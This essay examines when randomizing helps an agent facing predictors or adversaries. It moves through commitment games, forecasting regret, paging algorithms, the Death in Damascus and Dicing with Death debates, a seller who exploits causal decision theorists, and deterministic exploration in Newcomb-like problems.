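If both choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower then plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49. The follower then averages 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so it plays Right, and the leader averages 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49.

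This is Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes: 2 in the opaque box, if it is filled, and 1 in the transparent box. Down corresponds to one-boxing, Up to two-boxing and Right to filling the opaque box. The extra 0.49 is the profit that the narrator of *Cheating Omega* made with two quantum coins. It disappears if the follower sees the draw or samples the policy, because the leader then does best by always playing Down, which earns 2.

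It also makes careless exploration risky. If exploration raised the leader's probability of playing Up from 0.49 to 0.51, the follower would switch to Left and the leader's average payoff would drop from 2.49 to 0.51. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to study how hard it is to compute the best strategy to commit to. One method takes each of the follower's actions in turn and finds the probabilities that give the leader the highest average payoff while still making the follower choose that action. It then keeps the best of these results.

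### Forecasting against an adversary

The clearest case for randomizing comes from online prediction. In each of T rounds, a forecaster predicts 0 or 1, and an adversary then sets the outcome. If the forecaster is deterministic and the adversary knows its rule, the adversary can compute each forecast and choose the opposite outcome, making the forecaster wrong in all T rounds. Suppose we compare the forecaster with two experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. Exactly one of them is right in each round, so the better one is wrong at most T/2 times. Every deterministic rule therefore has regret of at least T/2 against this adversary.

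A randomized forecaster can avoid this. It gives both experts a weight of 1, and whenever an expert is wrong, it multiplies that expert's weight by e^(−η), where η is a small number. In each round it follows one expert, picked with probability proportional to the weights. The standard analysis shows that its expected number of mistakes exceeds the better expert's by at most

(ln 2)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the forecaster slow to abandon a bad expert, and a large one makes it overreact to recent mistakes. For T = 10,000, the best η is about 0.0235, which makes each term of the regret bound about 29.4, so the expected regret is at most about 59. The deterministic forecaster's regret over the same number of rounds is at least 5,000.

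This guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the weights and every past draw. If it also knows the current draw, it can set the opposite outcome every time, and the randomized forecaster is also wrong in all 10,000 rounds.

Regret somewhat overstates how well the experts would have done. If the forecaster had said 0 in every round, the adversary would have answered with 1 in every round, so the policy regret of the deterministic forecaster is zero. Randomizing does reduce the number of mistakes from 10,000 to about 5,000 on average, much as the coin gives the man in Damascus an even chance.

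Sometimes an agent can get the same protection without secrecy. A forecaster that places bets can split its stake across the outcomes in proportion to the weights. It then receives for certain what the randomized forecaster would receive on average, and there is no random draw for the adversary to discover. This doesn't work when the action can't be divided, as when a driver must choose between two roads.

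### Adversaries that see past coin tosses

In forecasting, each round's loss is fixed before the adversary sees the random draw. With many other decisions, an adversary can still influence the consequences after seeing the draw, which makes randomizing much less useful. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) studies games in which an adversary makes a series of requests and an algorithm must answer each before seeing the next.

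The main example is a computer with fast memory for K pages of data. If a program needs a page that is not in fast memory, the computer must fetch it and choose a page to throw out. An algorithm is c-competitive if it never makes more than c times the fewest fetches possible in hindsight, plus a constant. An adversary that knows a deterministic algorithm can keep requesting the page the algorithm has just thrown out, and no deterministic algorithm can be c-competitive with c below K.

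How far randomizing helps depends on what the adversary sees and on how its own costs are counted:

- An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but has to write down all its requests in advance. A randomized algorithm can then achieve a ratio of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. With 100 pages, this is about 5.2 instead of 100.
- An adaptive online adversary sees each answer before making its next request, but has to serve its own requests as it goes along. An algorithm that throws out a random page has a ratio of K against it, no better than a deterministic algorithm.
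- An adaptive offline adversary also sees each answer, and works out the cheapest way to serve its requests at the end. The same random algorithm now has a ratio of about 519 with 100 pages, far worse than a good deterministic one.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that, in any game of this kind, if some randomized algorithm meets a given bound against the adaptive offline adversary, so does some deterministic one. The proof treats the problem as a game between a player who makes requests and a player who answers them. If the requester had a strategy that forced the cost above the bound whatever the answers were, it would work for every sequence of coin tosses, and no randomized algorithm would meet the bound. Since one does, the requester has no such strategy. Every request must therefore have an answer that still leaves the requester without one, and a deterministic algorithm can always give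 that answer.

A related theorem limits how much randomizing can help against the adaptive online adversary. If a randomized algorithm is c-competitive against this adversary, some deterministic algorithm has a ratio of at most c². The benefit could still be large, since the best deterministic ratio might be 100 when the randomized ratio is 10.

These results prove that a good deterministic algorithm exists, but they don't always provide a way to find it. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game by Deng and Mahajan in which a computable randomized algorithm performs perfectly while no computable deterministic algorithm achieves any fixed ratio. But Ben-David and colleagues also show how to construct the deterministic algorithm explicitly for many of the games that matter in practice. A designer whose adversary can punish each random draw after seeing it therefore has little reason to rely on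 randomness, except that the randomized algorithm may be much simpler to write down.

### Paying for a coin to escape Death

Philosophers disagree about whether it can be rational to pay for unpredictability. In Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), the man in Damascus can buy a truly random coin for a small fee. Death can predict whether he will buy it and, if he doesn't, which city he will choose, but not how the coin will land.

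In Levinstein and Soares's version, the man's life is worth 1,000 dollars and the coin costs 1 dollar. If he chooses a city himself, he dies. If he buys the coin, he survives half the time, which is worth 500 − 1 = 499 dollars. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends buying the coin, but causal decision theory does not. If d is the man's probability that Death is in Damascus, fleeing is worth 1,000d and staying is worth 1,000(1 − d). These add up to 1,000, so at least one is worth 500 or more, while the coin is worth 499 whatever d is. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of causal decision theory would refuse the coin in practice.

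One reply is that the man does not need to buy randomness. Lu's *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation that defends causal decision theory, cites William Harper's view that a man who keeps wavering between the cities will have "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If he is then as unpredictable as the coin, he gains nothing by paying for it. He could also toss his own penny instead of giving it to the merchant.

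Everything then depends on whether Death can foresee how his indecision ends. Wolfgang Schwarz sets out the possibilities in a blog post that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*. Survival is worth 10 and the coin costs a small fee:

| Can Death foresee the coin? | Can Death foresee how indecision ends? | Average from indecision | Average from the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
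| Yes | No | 5 | 0 minus the fee |
| No | Yes | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 minus the fee |

Only the third row supports Ahmed. It describes many computer programs well, though it may seem contrived for a human. If a program breaks ties with a stored seed, a predictor's copy will break them the same way. The copy can't reproduce the output of a hardware random number generator, so for such a program, buying the coin means paying for that hardware.

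Lu doubts that the third row makes sense. Death might predict the man by fitting a statistical model to his past, but nothing in his past resembles this encounter. Death might instead simulate his deliberation, but Lu argues that the simulation would end in the same indecision, and that if the man cannot tell how his deliberation will end, neither can Death. This seems doubtful as a general argument, because an observer with a faster computer and a copy of the agent can easily predict a tie-breaking rule that the agent itself cannot predict.

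In the other argument, Lu compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. In the first version, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements, and the gadget is clearly worth using. In the second, the goalkeeper makes his prediction the moment the kicker steps onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget no longer helps the kicker and still leaves a scar, because the goalkeeper has already decided where to dive. Lu also thinks people want to buy Ahmed's coin because they confuse the two versions.

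Yet if this goalkeeper also saves 99% of deliberate kicks, kickers who use the gadget score half the time and the others score 1% of the time. Lu accepts that causal decision theorists would do badly against Death under Ahmed's assumptions, but blames the situation. The disagreement is again more about acts than about policies, because someone who designed the man's policy before Death made the forecast would influence the forecast. Even under causal decision theory, the designer should have him buy the coin.

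Schwarz, who also defends causal decision theory, gives a different answer for the third row. A man who expects to remain undecided is sure to die, so he would rather do anything else. If he settles on a city, the other one looks better, and if he settles on the coin, going straight to either city looks slightly better because it saves the fee. No choice is stable, so causal decision theory does not recommend indecision or anything else. Schwarz admits this is awkward, but suggests imagining that the fee is the loss of both arms. A man who was sure he would lose his arms could reason that Death had no deliberate choice to foresee, and that he might as well keep them and pick a city.

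Some predictors foresee random choices better than deliberate ones. In *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021), Schwarz imagines that Death predicts which city a man will go to and waits for him there. Death is right about 60% of deliberate choices and 100% of choices that result from indecision, so the man survives 40% of the time if he picks a city and goes there, and never if he wavers. Schwarz is tempted to say that the man should just pick a city, although whichever he picks, the other would have given him a 60% chance of survival.

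In the comments, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects to evaluating indecision as if it were another option. He argues that the theory would then both require the man to end up undecided between the cities and forbid it. Schwarz agrees that indecision is not an option, but says that any theory that recommends it must take its disadvantages into account.

Schwarz's post also describes a case in which the only obviously stable choice is terrible. The god Dionysos foresees where a traveller will go, even if the choice comes out of indecision. The traveller loses 1 if he goes to Aleppo or Damascus when Dionysos expects him there. If he goes to a third city, Homs, when Dionysos expects him there, he loses 20, but he would have lost 25 in either of the other cities. Homs is therefore the only ratifiable choice. By the rule for predictors who foresee the result of a draw, the traveller should choose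 Aleppo or Damascus and lose 1. Schwarz is unsure, because a two-boxer could defend going to Homs in the same way as taking both boxes. Gallow would avoid Homs with these numbers, but would go there if the loss of 25 were 30.

### A seller who predicts the buyer

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), the predictor is a seller with a financial motive. She offers a buyer two boxes for one dollar each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, she put three dollars in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

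A buyer who picks a box finds money in it a quarter of the time and loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25 dollars on average. Under causal decision theory, he should buy anyway. At least one box contains money, so he must give at least one of them a probability of one half or more of containing it, and buying that box seems to gain him at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 dollars. The seller can profit even if she is right only 51% of the time, by putting 2.02 dollars in the box instead of three. The buyer still expects to gain a cent, and she makes about a cent on each sale.

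The buyer's obvious defence is to choose a box by tossing a coin whose result she cannot predict. If she has filled one box, he then finds it half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But a little exploration would not protect him. Suppose she knows his odds and always fills the box he is less likely to buy. If he buys the empty box 99% of the time, he loses an average of 97 cents a round. He breaks even only if he buys the filled box a third of the time.

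Oesterheld and Conitzer see several weaknesses in defending causal decision theory by having the buyer flip a coin to choose a box. The theory never strictly prefers flipping the coin. It permits this only when both boxes look equally good, and then it also permits choosing alphabetically, which the seller can predict. If she always adds a cent to one box, the two may no longer look equally good, and the theory would then rule out the coin flip. People also randomize badly without help. An online program that predicts its opponents' moves in rock-paper-scissors had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million.

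The seller can also penalize a buyer for randomizing. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that even if she cannot predict how a coin will land, the decision to toss it should be as predictable as any other. She could therefore leave both boxes empty when she expects a buyer to randomize, as Nozick's predictor does. This protects her from buyers who toss coins, but she may also lose sales, because a buyer who thinks she expects him to toss a coin will assume both boxes are empty and keep his money.

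She avoids this problem if she can watch him choose and empty the boxes when he takes out a coin. Tossing it now causes him to lose his dollar, so causal decision theory rules it out, and he goes back to picking a box deliberately. His average results against the different sellers are as follows:

| Seller | He picks a box | He tosses a coin | He buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot foresee the coin | −0.25 | +0.50 | 0 |
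| Foresees the coin as well as a deliberate choice | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Empties the boxes when she sees a coin | −0.25 | −1.00 | 0 |

A buyer who knows which seller he faces should toss the coin in the first row and walk away in the others. If he doesn't know, he can lose a dollar by tossing it, but he never loses money by walking away. When no hidden coin is available, evidential decision theory recommends walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a cautious version of causal decision theory that does too. Under this version, the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the worst of them. It still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

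A causal decision theorist who foresees the trap can still lose money by paying to avoid it. Suppose that on Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

### Exploring without randomness

An agent that is still learning can explore deterministically. It can follow a schedule, such as trying each arm in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Or, like UCB, it can use optimistic value estimates for actions it has rarely tried.

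Both methods work about as well as epsilon-exploration in an ordinary bandit, but they can work far better in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent takes both boxes in every hundredth round and one box in all the others, and the predictor can work this out. Nozick's predictor doesn't penalize the agent, because it never randomizes. The agent averages 990,010 dollars a round, compared with 10 dollars if it explored at random at the same rate. Another predictor might run the agent 500 times and fill the box only if every run takes one box. Those runs will also all give the same result, provided that the predictor runs the agent as it will be in that round.

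A deterministic agent also learns which action is better. It gives one action probability 1 in each round, so predictors that read its odds or sample its policy forecast the action it takes, as draw-seeing predictors would. With Bell and colleagues' prizes of 10 and 5, two-boxing pays 5 whenever the agent tries it and one-boxing pays 10. UCB would therefore come to one-box in nearly every round. A value learner that settles on one policy cannot settle on one-boxing, but UCB's policy never settles in the required sense, because it keeps switching completely to two-boxing for a round at a time.

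This works only if the predictor can tell what the agent will do in each round. If it bases its prediction on the agent's behaviour over the past year, it will fill the box in a scheduled two-boxing round, and the agent will collect 15 and wrongly conclude that two-boxing is better. A predictor that reads the agent's code but not its memory can fail in the same way with UCB, because UCB's next action depends on all the rewards it has received.

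An agent loses in Death in Damascus if its choice is predictable, and as Abram Demski notes in the comments on *Predictable Exploration*, an agent that explores its actions predictably does not learn when to randomize. A designer can fix this by adding "toss a coin" to the list of actions. UCB would then try the coin toss as it would any other action, find that its average reward is 5, and choose it from then on. Only the outcome of the toss would have to be hidden from the predictor.

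An adversary that controls the rewards can exploit a deterministic explorer such as UCB, just as it can exploit a deterministic forecaster. With two arms, the adversary works out which one UCB will pull next, then makes that arm pay nothing and the other pay a dollar. After T rounds UCB has earned nothing, while always pulling the better arm would have earned at least T/2 dollars. Knowing the next pull also makes it easy for an adversary to tamper with UCB's records.

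A fixed schedule can mislead an agent even if nobody is trying to exploit it. If a shop tries out a new price every seventh day, and that day is a Sunday, it learns only how well the product sells at that price on Sundays and may apply the result to the whole week. Random exploration spreads the trials over all seven days. Medical researchers assign treatments at random partly to avoid the same kind of bias. The shop could also rotate the day, but rotation only corrects for patterns the shop has thought of.

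In a repeated game, an opponent can use a published schedule to see when the agent will defect. A patient opponent might forgive the defection, because it knows the move was planned and will not recur until the next scheduled date. A selfish opponent will defect in the same round, so the agent gets a payoff of 1 instead of 5 and learns nothing about defecting against a cooperator. An opponent playing grim trigger stops cooperating after the first defection, whether scheduled or random.
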